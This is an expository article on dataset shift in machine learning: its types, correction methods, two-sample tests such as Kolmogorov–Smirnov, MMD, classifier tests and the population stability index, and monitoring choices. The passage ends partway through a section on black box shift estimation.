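# Detecting, characterizing and decomposing dataset shift in real data

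## Types of shift and the correction each one assumes

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a predictive model learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's email has to sort this year's, and a hospital may buy a diagnostic model fitted to another hospital's patients. Textbook machine learning methods assume that both sets of data come from the same distribution, and the accuracy a developer measures before release carries over to use only to the extent that this assumption holds.

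X stands for the inputs (an email's text, a scan) and Y for the label or outcome to predict (spam or not, ill or healthy). The source distribution P, with density p(x, y), produced the training data, and the target distribution Q, with density q(x, y), produces the data the model is used on. Dataset shift is any difference between these two joint distributions. Someone who runs a deployed model will want to know whether a recent batch of data has shifted, what has shifted, and how much of any loss in accuracy each change explains.

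Most of the vocabulary for dataset shift dates from 2000 to 2012, when statisticians and machine-learning researchers named the common types of shift and paired each with a correction. Each correction assumes that some part of the joint distribution stayed the same, so a practitioner who picks one is also assuming a particular type of shift.

### Two factorizations of one distribution

The same joint distribution can be written as a product in two ways:

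p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The product p(x) p(y|x) describes drawing an input and then a label for it. The product p(y) p(x|y) describes drawing a class and then a member of that class. Each of the four factors has a type of shift named for it:

- Covariate shift: the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. A clinic sees more elderly patients, but the risk at a given age and with given symptoms is what it was.
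- Concept shift: p(y|x), the relationship between inputs and outcome, changes. The same symptoms now carry a different risk.
- Label shift: the label distribution p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. A disease becomes more common, but those who have it look as they always did.
- Class-conditional shift: p(x|y) changes, so that members of a class look different.

Covariate shift assumes that P(y|x) stays fixed while P(x) changes, and label shift assumes that P(x|y) stays fixed while P(y) changes. These assumptions make them the "pure" types and allow ready-made corrections. Concept shift, a change in P(y|x), and class-conditional shift, a change in P(x|y), don't assume that the other factor stays fixed. When more than one component changes, each for separate reasons, the result is a compound shift.

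The names for these types of shift vary. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives "population drift" as another term for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other terms for label shift. The names already varied enough by 2012 that *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, by Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, tried to establish a common vocabulary. Terms such as "temporal" or "environmental" shift describe where a change came from, and a University of Pennsylvania lecture note, *distribution shift*, treats them as mostly orthogonal to the types above.

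The cause of a shift still matters because it often determines which factors of the joint distribution change. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) goes through the practical causes, including sample selection. Suppose a record from the target population enters the training set with probability s(x, y). Then p(x, y) is proportional to s(x, y) q(x, y). If s depends only on x, it cancels out of p(y|x) and the result is covariate shift. If s depends only on y, it cancels out of p(x|y) and the result is label shift, as when a developer discards most of the healthy cases to balance a dataset. If s depends on both, both conditionals change in general.

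Two other causes on Storkey's list don't fit the pure types well. He used "domain shift" for a change in measurement. Some underlying quantity x₀ keeps its relationship to y, but the observer sees only x = f(x₀), and f changes with the lighting, the camera or the units. In "source component shift", the data come from several subpopulations whose proportions change, as when traffic on a university's network changes as different groups of students come and go. Each subpopulation can keep its own p(x, y) while p(x), p(y), p(y|x) and p(x|y) all change in the pooled data. Storkey suggests that source component shift may be the most common form of dataset shift, but he supports this with examples rather than a count.

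### Input weights for covariate shift

The standard correction for covariate shift comes from Shimodaira, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). It rests on an identity from importance sampling. Let ℓ(x, y) be the model's loss on one example. If p(y|x) is the same in source and target, the expected loss on the target is

∫∫ q(x) p(y|x) ℓ(x, y) dy dx = ∫∫ p(x) p(y|x) [q(x)/p(x)] ℓ(x, y) dy dx

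The right-hand side is an average over the source distribution, with each example weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). So a developer with labelled source data but only unlabelled target inputs can estimate the density ratio and fit the model to the weighted examples. This requires no target labels because it assumes that p(y|x) has not changed.

Shimodaira showed that, with large samples, this ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true p(y|x). When the model is correctly specified, unweighted maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal.

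A regression example by Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira, in the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, shows the difference. The true relationship is a cubic, y = −x + x³, plus noise with standard deviation 0.3. The source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5; the target inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The model is a straight line, fitted to 100 source points. Weighting the least-squares fit by q(x)/p(x) gave a very different line from the unweighted fit, and one close to what ordinary least squares finds on data from the target itself. With unlimited data the unweighted slope would be +0.5 and the weighted slope −0.73, so weighting reverses even the direction of the fitted relationship. The weighted line fits much of the training data poorly, but it fits well where the target inputs lie because the cubic is nearly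 straight there.

The weights increase variance, since a few heavily weighted points can dominate the fit. For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira therefore proposed intermediate weights and an information criterion for choosing among them.

Storkey doubted that covariate shift requires any correction in principle. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk of lung cancer for a person with given habits, so a model that has p(y|x) right needs no adjustment. He saw the benefit of weighting as computational, because it lets a simple model fit well in the region that matters, without the richer model needed to fit everywhere. This seems right in principle, and it agrees with Shimodaira's result for correctly specified models. The practical case for weights is that few models are correctly specified, and even a flexible model has to be learned from finite data, which may be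 sparse where the target inputs fall.

Neither weights nor flexibility helps where the source has no data. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is undefined wherever p(x) is zero and q(x) is not. In another chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shai Ben-David constructed an extreme case. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on the hundredth decimal digit. The source contains only numbers with label 1, and the target only numbers with label 0. The rule p(y|x) is the same in both, so this is covariate shift, and no simple threshold on x can separate the two sets of inputs. Yet a predictor that always outputs 1 is perfect on the source and wrong on every target example.

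### Re-estimated class priors for label shift

Under label shift the correction acts on the model's outputs, and the model needs no retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), started from case-control studies, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people. A classifier trained on such data has a prior probability of illness of 50% built into it, whatever the true prevalence. If p(x|y) is the same in source and target, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability:

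q(y|x) = [q(y)/p(y)] p(y|x) / Σ_y′ [q(y′)/p(y′)] p(y′|x)

The correction multiplies the old probability for each class by the ratio of the new prior to the old, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one. If a classifier is trained on a case-control study in which half the participants are ill, then used where 10% of patients are ill, a predicted 90% probability of illness becomes 50%.

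The new prior q(y) is usually unknown. One can solve for it from the classifier's error rates, but Saerens and colleagues estimated it with the expectation-maximization algorithm, an iterative method for fitting models with unobserved quantities (here the labels). The procedure starts from the class frequencies in the training data. Each round uses the formula above to correct the classifier's probabilities for every target example, then takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate of the prior. The rounds repeat until the estimate stabilizes. A round never lowers the likelihood of the target inputs, though the procedure can in principle stop at a local maximum.

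They tested the method on an artificial two-class problem with 20 numerical features. They trained a neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases in which one class's share ranged from 10% to 90%. Over ten runs, the method estimated a true share of 10% as 14.7% on average, and a true share of 90% as 85.6%. When the true share was 10%, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% for a correction that used the true prior. With no shift, it lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. These are good results, but the test sets differed from the training set only in class proportions, so the experiment shows how well the method works under label shift and gives no evidence on how often label shift occurs.

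### The causal reading

A practitioner with unlabelled target data therefore needs a way to choose between the two corrections. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) proposed using the direction of cause and effect to decide.

The central assumption of Schölkopf and colleagues is that the mechanism that turns a cause C into an effect E is independent of the distribution of the cause. Knowing p(c) therefore reveals nothing about p(e|c), and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. If the inputs cause the label, p(y|x) should stay the same when p(x) changes, which is covariate shift. Their example is splicing, in which a genomic sequence determines where the cell's machinery cuts it, and the machinery is plausibly much the same across species whose sequences differ. If the label causes the inputs, the stable mechanism is p(x|y).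 They called prediction in this case anticausal, since the model has to infer a cause from its effect. For example, a person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image. If people start to write more 7s, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not, which is label shift.

Medical diagnosis is usually anticausal because diseases cause symptoms. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) gave the example of a model whose only input is whether the patient coughs. A cough is ordinarily weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough may rise substantially, while the probability of a cough given pneumonia can stay the same. A correction that holds p(y|x) fixed would then be wrong.

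The argument assumes that the analyst knows which way causation runs between X and Y and that no hidden common cause links them. It makes one kind of change the default but does not rule out others, and mechanisms do change. Schölkopf and colleagues noted that Storkey had already described cases in which both p(c) and p(e|c) change, for instance when the selection of records depends on a common effect of the two variables.

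Their own evidence was for a related prediction. If mechanism and cause are independent, extra unlabelled inputs should not help a model that predicts effects from causes, but may help one that predicts causes from effects. They re-examined published results, including a regression study in which they judged seven datasets to be anticausal and nine causal. Unlabelled data reduced error in all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016) and made no significant difference in the causal ones (p = 0.65). This supports the independence assumption, but the numbers were small throughout and the sorting was partly a matter of judgement. They did not use any of the datasets to test what happens under shift.

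### One change, two descriptions

Covariate shift and label shift look like rival events. Often they are better understood as rival descriptions, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence makes the relationship exact. KL(X, Y) is the average, over examples drawn from the target, of log [q(x, y)/p(x, y)]. It is zero when the two joint distributions agree and positive otherwise. Because the joint density is a product, its log ratio is a sum, and each factorization gives a different sum:

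KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

Here KL(X) is the divergence between the target and source distributions of inputs, and KL(Y) is the same for labels. KL(Y|X) is the divergence between q(y|x) and p(y|x), averaged over target inputs, and KL(X|Y) is the same for the class-conditional distributions, averaged over target labels.

The total KL divergence is fixed, but how it divides depends on the factorization. Under pure label shift, KL(X|Y) = 0, so KL(Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X). An analyst who works with p(y) and p(x|y) sees one change, in how common the classes are. An analyst who works with p(x) and p(y|x) will generally see two changes in the same data, a shift in the inputs and a concept shift. Under pure covariate shift, KL(Y|X) = 0, so KL(X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y). The first analyst will then generally see the single change in the inputs as two changes, one in how common the classes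 are and one in the distribution of inputs within each class.

Both pure types can hold at once only if KL(Y|X) and KL(X|Y) are both zero. Then q(x, y)/p(x, y) equals both q(x)/p(x) and q(y)/p(y) wherever p(x, y) is positive, so the ratio cannot vary with y when x is fixed, or with x when y is fixed. If every input can occur with every label, the ratio must be the same everywhere, which means it is 1 and nothing has shifted.

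The exceptions are cases where the classes do not overlap in this way. The main one is a label that x determines completely, which *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, mentions as a degenerate case. If each image shows unmistakably either a cat or a dog, then a higher proportion of cats changes p(x) and p(y) but not p(y|x) or p(x|y), so the shift is both label shift and covariate shift. Covariate shift can still occur without label shift. If the cats in the target are mostly kittens, p(y|x) is still fixed but p(x|y) is not, so the shift is covariate shift only.

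### Why unlabelled data leave the type open

Lipton and colleagues open their paper with a pneumonia model trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which showed the disease. For months the model flags about 0.1% of patients, but during one week in January it flags 5%. The model has not changed, so the inputs must have, but this does not establish that pneumonia has become more common.

A hypothetical example shows how much remains unknown. At a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, a model flags 90% of the ill patients (its sensitivity) and 10% of the healthy ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% of all patients, but some months later it flags 34%.

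The disease may have spread. If the error rates are unchanged, at a prevalence of 30% the classifier would flag 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34% of scans. Or the clinic may have bought a new scanner whose images make healthy tissue look suspicious. With prevalence still at 10%, a false-positive rate of 27.8% gives 9% + 0.278 × 90% = 34%. Covariate shift could also explain the 34%, if other doctors now refer more patients with worrying scans but the risk of disease is unchanged among both flagged and unflagged patients. Prevalence would then be 17.8%.

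| | Before | Disease spread | New scanner | Referrals changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 18% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Prevalence | 10% | 30% | 10% | 17.8% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95.5% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 27.8% | 20.7% |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 50% | 79% | 26% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 74% | 82% |
| KL(X) | | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| KL of Y given X | | 0.081 | 0.039 | 0 |
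| KL(Y) | | 0.154 | 0 | 0.028 |
| KL of X given Y | | 0 | 0.112 | 0.045 |

The divergences treat the flag as the whole input and use natural logarithms. KL(X), the only one of the four that the clinic can compute without diagnoses, is the same under every explanation, but the probability that a flagged patient is ill is about four in five if the disease has spread and about one in four if the scanner is to blame. The causal reading favours label shift here, since disease causes the appearance of the scan, but it cannot rule out a change in the scanner, which would alter the mechanism itself. An automatic prior correction would report a prevalence of 30% in all three cases and raise every patient's estimated risk to match, which can do harm if the shift is of another type.

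Unlabelled data can reveal only q(x), and any q(x) can be combined with any q(y|x) to make a valid joint distribution. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) describes the extreme case, where source and target inputs have identical distributions. The inputs alone then suggest that performance has not changed, yet the target labels could be anything. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* also concludes that, without assumptions about the shift, it is not feasible to meaningfully predict the target labels or even their distribution.

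Unlabelled data can still rule out pure label shift, which requires the target inputs to be a mixture of the old class-conditional distributions. At the old error rates, no mixture of ill and healthy patients would lead the clinic's model to flag 95% of them, so a flag rate that high would rule out label shift. Checking the full images would be a stricter test than checking the flag rate, because a new scanner may well leave traces that no mixture of old images contains. Covariate shift has no equivalent check, because any q(x) is compatible with an unchanged p(y|x) as long as the target inputs fall within the range of the source.

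Stronger assumptions can make it possible to identify what changed. Schölkopf and colleagues outlined what they called rough ideas for a case in which the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, and only the distribution of the cause or only that of the noise has changed. The distribution of the effect is then a convolution of the distributions of the function's output and the noise. Under further conditions, its Fourier transform can be used to tell which of the two changed.

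Chen and colleagues assumed instead that the labels and a few of the features shift together, while the distribution of the remaining features, given those, stays fixed. In their example of customer churn, churn rises in some states and falls in others, but the other features of customers with a given state and outcome are distributed as before. Under this "sparse joint shift", unlabelled data are enough to identify the target distribution, provided that the distribution of the unshifted features differs enough between combinations of label and shifted features. Label shift and some covariate shift are special cases. The assumption would not help in the clinic example, where the single input leaves no unshifted features.

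A modest number of labels is more useful for telling the possible causes apart. Among 50 flagged patients, the clinic should expect about 40 to be ill if the disease has spread, 25 if referrals have changed and 13 if the scanner is at fault.

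## Two-sample tests for high-dimensional data

Before the clinic's staff look for the cause of a rise in the share of patients flagged, from 18% to 34%, they need to know whether chance alone could produce it. The standard tool is a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution.

The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that P = Q. The analyst chooses a false-alarm rate α, usually 5%, and computes a statistic that tends to grow as the samples differ more. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below α, which happens with probability at most α when P = Q. The test's power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when P and Q differ.

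For a categorical feature such as the flag, the usual choice is Pearson's chi-squared test. Its statistic is

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E

where O is the observed count in each category of each sample, and E is the count that the pooled proportions would give. With C categories and no change, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

If the clinic compares 50 patients from before with 50 from after, 9 of the earlier patients and 17 of the later ones are flagged. X² is then 3.3, below the 3.84 needed at the 5% level. With 500 patients on each side, the same percentages give an X² of 33.3 and a p-value below one in ten million. With 50 on each side, the test has only about a 45% chance of detecting a change this large, and it would need about 117 on each side to reach 80%. A small batch that passes the test is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

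Many statistics have no convenient distribution under the null hypothesis, but a permutation test can approximate it by simulation. The analyst pools the two samples, randomly splits them into groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic, repeating this many times. The p-value is approximately the share of random splits that give a statistic at least as large as the one from the original samples. This works because, if P = Q and the examples are independent, it makes no difference which sample an example came from.

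### Testing one feature at a time

For a continuous feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares cumulative distribution functions. F_P(t) is the share of source examples with a value of at most t, F_Q(t) is the same for the target, and the statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over t of |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)|

The test assumes independent examples but no particular shape of distribution. With n source and m target examples, the null hypothesis fails at level α when D exceeds approximately

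√(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

At α = 0.05 the first factor is 1.358. With 500 examples on each side the second factor is 0.0632, so the gap must exceed about 0.086.

Real data have many features, and testing each one at the 5% level increases the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests would produce at least one in 40% of batches. With K tests, the Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses it for shift detection because it needs no assumption about how the tests depend on each other. The correction loses some power, especially when the features are strongly correlated.

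| Features tested | Level for each test | Gap needed, 500 per side | Gap needed, 100,000 per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.109 | 0.008 |
| 784 (each pixel of a 28 × 28 image) | 0.00006 | 0.144 | 0.010 |

The threshold rises slowly with the number of features and falls quickly with the number of examples. If patients' ages are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 20 years, a gap of 0.086 corresponds to a change of about 4.3 years in the mean age. A gap of 0.006 corresponds to less than four months, a change that would make few models perform noticeably worse.

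With 100,000 examples in each sample, even trivial changes produce a significant result. The test is working correctly, because its null hypothesis is that the two distributions are exactly equal, which is rarely true of data collected at different times. A significant result shows that the distributions differ, but the practical importance of the difference depends on its size and its effect on the model. Analysts with large samples should decide in advance how large a change would matter and report the estimated size of the change along with the p-value.

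Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features relate to one another. If height and weight become less correlated but each keeps the same distribution, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on either one has no difference to detect.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues set out in 2012, compares all features jointly. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/γ²), which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For source inputs x₁…xₙ and target inputs z₁…zₘ, the unbiased estimate is

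MMD² = [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ)

This is the average similarity within the source, plus the average within the target, minus twice the average between them. Leaving out each example's similarity to itself removes an upward bias, so the estimate can be slightly negative when nothing has changed. For a "characteristic" kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only if P = Q. A permutation test gives the p-value.

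The kernel width γ sets the scale at which the test compares examples. Almost no two examples count as similar when γ is very small, and all of them do when it is very large. The usual rule, the median heuristic, sets γ to the median distance between pairs of examples in the pooled data. The test sums over all pairs, so its computing time grows with the square of the sample size.

### Training a classifier as a test

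Another way to compare samples is to train a domain classifier, which tries to tell source examples from target examples. Jerome Friedman proposed the idea in 2003, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab worked out its properties for modern classifiers in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). The analyst labels source examples 0 and an equal number of target examples 1, shuffles them together, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If P = Q, no classifier can do better than chance, so the number of correct answers among N held-out examples follows a binomial distribution with probability ½.

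With 500 examples on each side and half of the pool held out, N is 500. The accuracy must then exceed about 53.7% at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power is approximately

Φ[(ε√N − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% gives a power of 72% with 500 held-out examples, and needs about 620 for 80%. One with a true accuracy of 51% needs about 15,500. More training data may raise ε but leave fewer examples for N, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as the central trade-off of the method.

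A test using a small neural network detected the difference between papers on Bayesian methods and papers on deep learning from the machine-learning conference NIPS in every trial, with 216 held-out examples. The MMD detected it in 91% of trials. On a one-dimensional problem, separating a normal distribution from a Student's t-distribution, a classical test for one-dimensional data did best. The classifier is most appealing for complex data, where it learns its own representation. Its most confident predictions also show where the two samples differ.

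Later work has tried to use more of the available information. Accuracy counts a barely correct answer the same as a confident one, and *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) attributes the low power of accuracy-based tests to this discreteness and to setting aside data for training. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) replaces accuracy with the predicted probabilities. The odds that an example belongs to one sample equal the likelihood ratio times a known constant, so the resulting test approximates a likelihood-ratio test.

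Unequal sample sizes cause a separate problem. If 95% of the pool comes from the source, a classifier that always answers "source" is 95% accurate, and this may be the most accurate rule available even when P and Q differ. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) proposes moving the classifier's cutoff so that errors on the two samples count equally.

### Why power falls as dimension grows

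Kernel tests can lose power in high dimensions, though for some years researchers commonly believed otherwise. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traced that belief to two mistakes.

Whether a two-sample test appears to lose power as dimension increases depends on the example used to evaluate it. Suppose two normal distributions have unit variance in every direction and differ only in their means. If the means differ by 1 in every coordinate, each added dimension provides more evidence of the difference, and the test may appear unaffected by dimension. If they differ by 1 in a single coordinate, the added dimensions contribute only noise. Earlier experiments had used both designs without justifying either, and power held up in the first but fell quickly in the second. Reddi and colleagues proposed that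 a fair comparison should hold the KL divergence between the two distributions constant as dimension increases, which the single-coordinate design does.

The other mistake was to infer a test's power from how accurately the MMD can be estimated. The estimation error has a bound that does not depend on dimension, but the true MMD can shrink as dimensions are added, until it is too small to distinguish from zero with the same precision.

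A shift in the mean of one feature is harder to detect from distances between examples when there are many other features. If the features are independent and standard normal in d dimensions, the squared distance between two source examples has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). Moving the target mean by 1 in one coordinate adds only 1 to the average squared distance between a source and a target example, while the standard deviation is about 9 in 10 dimensions and about 89 in 1,000.

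In simulations with fair alternatives, Reddi and colleagues found that power fell with dimension at every kernel width they tried. The median heuristic gave the highest power for normal distributions, but much wider kernels did better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails.

### Learned kernels

The Gaussian kernel scores similarity in the same way everywhere, whether or not a direction matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, learned the kernel from the data instead. A neural network φ turns each example into a set of features, and the kernel is

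k(x, z) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(z)) + ε] q(x, z)

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the learned features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a small positive number. The ε term guarantees that the true MMD is zero only when P = Q, even if the network learns poor features.

They trained the network to maximize the ratio of the estimated MMD² to its standard deviation under P ≠ Q, because this ratio largely determines power in large samples. Training and testing on the same examples would invalidate the p-value, so they learned the kernel on one part of the data and ran a permutation test on the other.

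The benefit of learning the kernel varied widely. In a comparison of real handwritten digits with digits from a generative model, using 400 test images of each kind, the learned kernel had a power of 99.6%, against 36% for a Gaussian kernel with an optimized width and 65% for a test based on classifier accuracy. On particle-physics data with only four features and 5,000 examples in each sample, the learned kernel had a power of 70% and the Gaussian kernel 66%. The learned kernel seems to help most when distances between raw inputs are a poor guide to how examples differ.

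A more realistic case was CIFAR-10.1, a set of images that Recht and colleagues collected to imitate the test set of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Models were less accurate on the new images, but Recht and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two sets with a classifier test. With 1,031 test images from each set, the learned kernel detected a difference in 74% of runs, compared with 45% for classifier accuracy and 32% for the Gaussian kernel. This is good evidence that the images differ, but it does not show that the difference caused the drop in accuracy.

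Liu and colleagues also showed that testing a classifier's accuracy is equivalent to an MMD test with a very coarse kernel that records only which side of the decision boundary an example falls on. Both approaches use part of the data to learn which differences to test for, and both need enough examples of the current shift to do so. A monitoring team would have to retrain for each new batch or accept that a kernel fitted to last month's shift may not suit this month's.

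Ma, Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *Two-Sample Homogeneity Test via Entropic Optimal Transport*, map a ball of evenly spread reference points onto each sample and measure the average squared distance between the two maps. Their test is particularly powerful when one distribution is a displaced version of the other, and the maps show the direction of the displacement. Another way to handle high-dimensional data is to compress it before testing, which Rabanser and colleagues tried on shifted images.

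### The population stability index

Banks have long monitored credit-scoring models with a simpler measure, the population stability index (PSI), now common in other industries too. The analyst divides a feature or score into bins, often ten with equal shares of the source data, and compares the share of examples in each bin:

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

The population stability index (PSI) equals the KL divergence from P to Q plus the KL divergence from Q to P. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and 0.25 or more means a change that requires action, but *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2.

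The PSI bands don't depend on sample size. Yurdakul and Naranjo showed that, when nothing has changed, PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the sample sizes and B is the number of bins. For ten bins, the 5% threshold for PSI is 0.338 with 100 examples in each sample and 0.034 with 1,000. With 100 in each, about one unchanged feature in five would have a PSI above 0.25 by chance.

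Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, measured the power of the calibrated test in simulations. When they moved the mean of a normal distribution by a quarter of a standard deviation, the test detected the shift in 32% of trials with 200 examples in each sample, 57% with 400 and 96% with 1,000. When there was no shift, the false alarm rate stayed between about 4% and 6%. They recommend at least 400 examples in the smaller sample and an expected count of at least five in every bin.

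Without binning, the PSI for a normal distribution whose mean moves by δ standard deviations is δ². The change in these simulations therefore has a true PSI of about 0.06, which counts as little change under the conventional bands even when the test detects it almost every time. A PSI of 0.25 means the mean has moved by half a standard deviation.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, regards this kind of disagreement as a failure of the bands. In Ba's simulated example, a banking chatbot receives 5,000 messages a week, and the share about account balances rises from 25% to 33%. The PSI is only 0.036, but the calibrated statistic is about 90, against a threshold of 9.5. The criticism is only partly fair, because the drift is also small on Ba's own scale, and whether to retrain the chatbot depends on how well it handles questions about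 balances. The bands are a crude guide to size, and they mislead mainly when analysts use them as tests.

Ba found that if the analyst calibrates the test as though the source proportions were known, when they come from a sample the same size as the target's, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 32% with five categories.

Rare bins can also have a large effect on the PSI. Suppose one bin's share rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and another's falls from 20% to 18%. The first change adds 0.0090 to the PSI and the second adds 0.0021, though the second involves four times as many people. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how a single bin can dominate the index and trigger false alarms. An empty bin makes the index undefined. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, remains defined when a bin is empty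 and never exceeds ln 2, but it had slightly less power in small samples in the simulations by Karasan and Hekimoğlu.

### Choosing a monitoring window

Monitoring a deployed model's data stream requires choosing a window size, the number of recent examples to test at once. Power calculations give a lower limit on this number. Ba derives a rule for the window size needed to detect a drift of a given size. For the chatbot with 5,000 reference messages, the rule requires about 2,420 new messages to detect a KL divergence of 0.015 with 90% power.

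That rule is for a statistic that estimates the size of the drift. Detecting that some drift exists takes less data, and about 570 messages would give the same power under the chi-squared approximation. In both cases the reference sample must also be large enough. With fewer than about 510 reference messages, the chi-squared test would not reach 90% power however long the window was, and Ba's rule needs about 1,600 reference messages.

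The right window length also depends on how fast the data change. A long window dilutes a sudden change with older data, while a short one may contain too few examples to reveal a gradual change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports this trade-off when monitoring a model's errors. The speed of the change is unknown in advance, and *The Window Dilemma* (2026) observes that most drift detectors leave the choice of window length to the user.

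The window size needed to detect a shift also depends on the test. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares detectors on a switch between two collections of aerial images. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of Kolmogorov–Smirnov that adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions over their whole range, had high detection rates even in the smallest windows. A detector based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much distributions differ, needed much larger windows. These rankings varied with the model and the target data, so a window that works in one deployment may not suit another.

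### Repeated tests and correlated data

A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over a year, if the tests are independent. Comparing each week's data with the same reference sample makes the tests dependent, and an unrepresentative reference can then cause false alarms week after week.

A Bonferroni correction can account for repeated tests as well as multiple features. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) divides α by the number of planned monitoring times. For ten features tested weekly for a year, α is divided by 520, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap needed with 500 examples on each side rises from 0.109 to 0.141. This correction requires a fixed end date. Sequential methods can control false alarms when monitoring has no set end date, and researchers also apply them to a model's errors.

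Correlation within a batch can do more damage, because it makes the sample look larger than it is. Suppose the clinic's 500 scans in each sample come from 50 patients with ten scans each, and the flags on two scans of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the flagged share is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what the chi-squared test assumes, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 40%. A permutation test can correct this by shuffling whole patients, provided that the patients are independent, but not by shuffling individual scans, which breaks up the correlated groups.

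## Testing the classifier's outputs instead of the raw data

A scan contains many thousands of pixels, but the clinic's chi-squared test used only one fact about each scan: whether the model flagged the patient. A trained classifier compresses every input into a few numbers that matter for its task. A two-sample test on those numbers can avoid much of the power loss that comes with high dimensions. In 2018 Lipton and colleagues worked out when such a test is enough to detect label shift, and how to measure the shift from the same predictions. Rabanser and colleagues then tried the test on many other kinds of shift.

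### Black box shift estimation

Black box shift estimation uses a classifier's predictions to estimate how the label distribution has changed. It doesn't require knowing how the classifier makes those predictions.

Write ŷ for the predicted label. Because label shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged and the prediction depends only on the input, the classifier's confusion rates carry over to the target:

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

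If the clinic's model flagged 90% of ill patients before, it still does. Summing over the true classes gives the frequency of each predicted label in the target:

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) w(y), where w(y) = q(y)/p(y)

Each predicted label gives one equation, and each true label has one unknown weight. In matrix form, the equations are μ = Cw, where w holds the weights and μ holds the frequencies of the predicted labels in the target. The confusion matrix C holds the share of source examples with each combination of predicted and true label. The developer estimates C from labelled source data kept out of training and μ from unlabelled target data, then computes w = C⁻¹μ.

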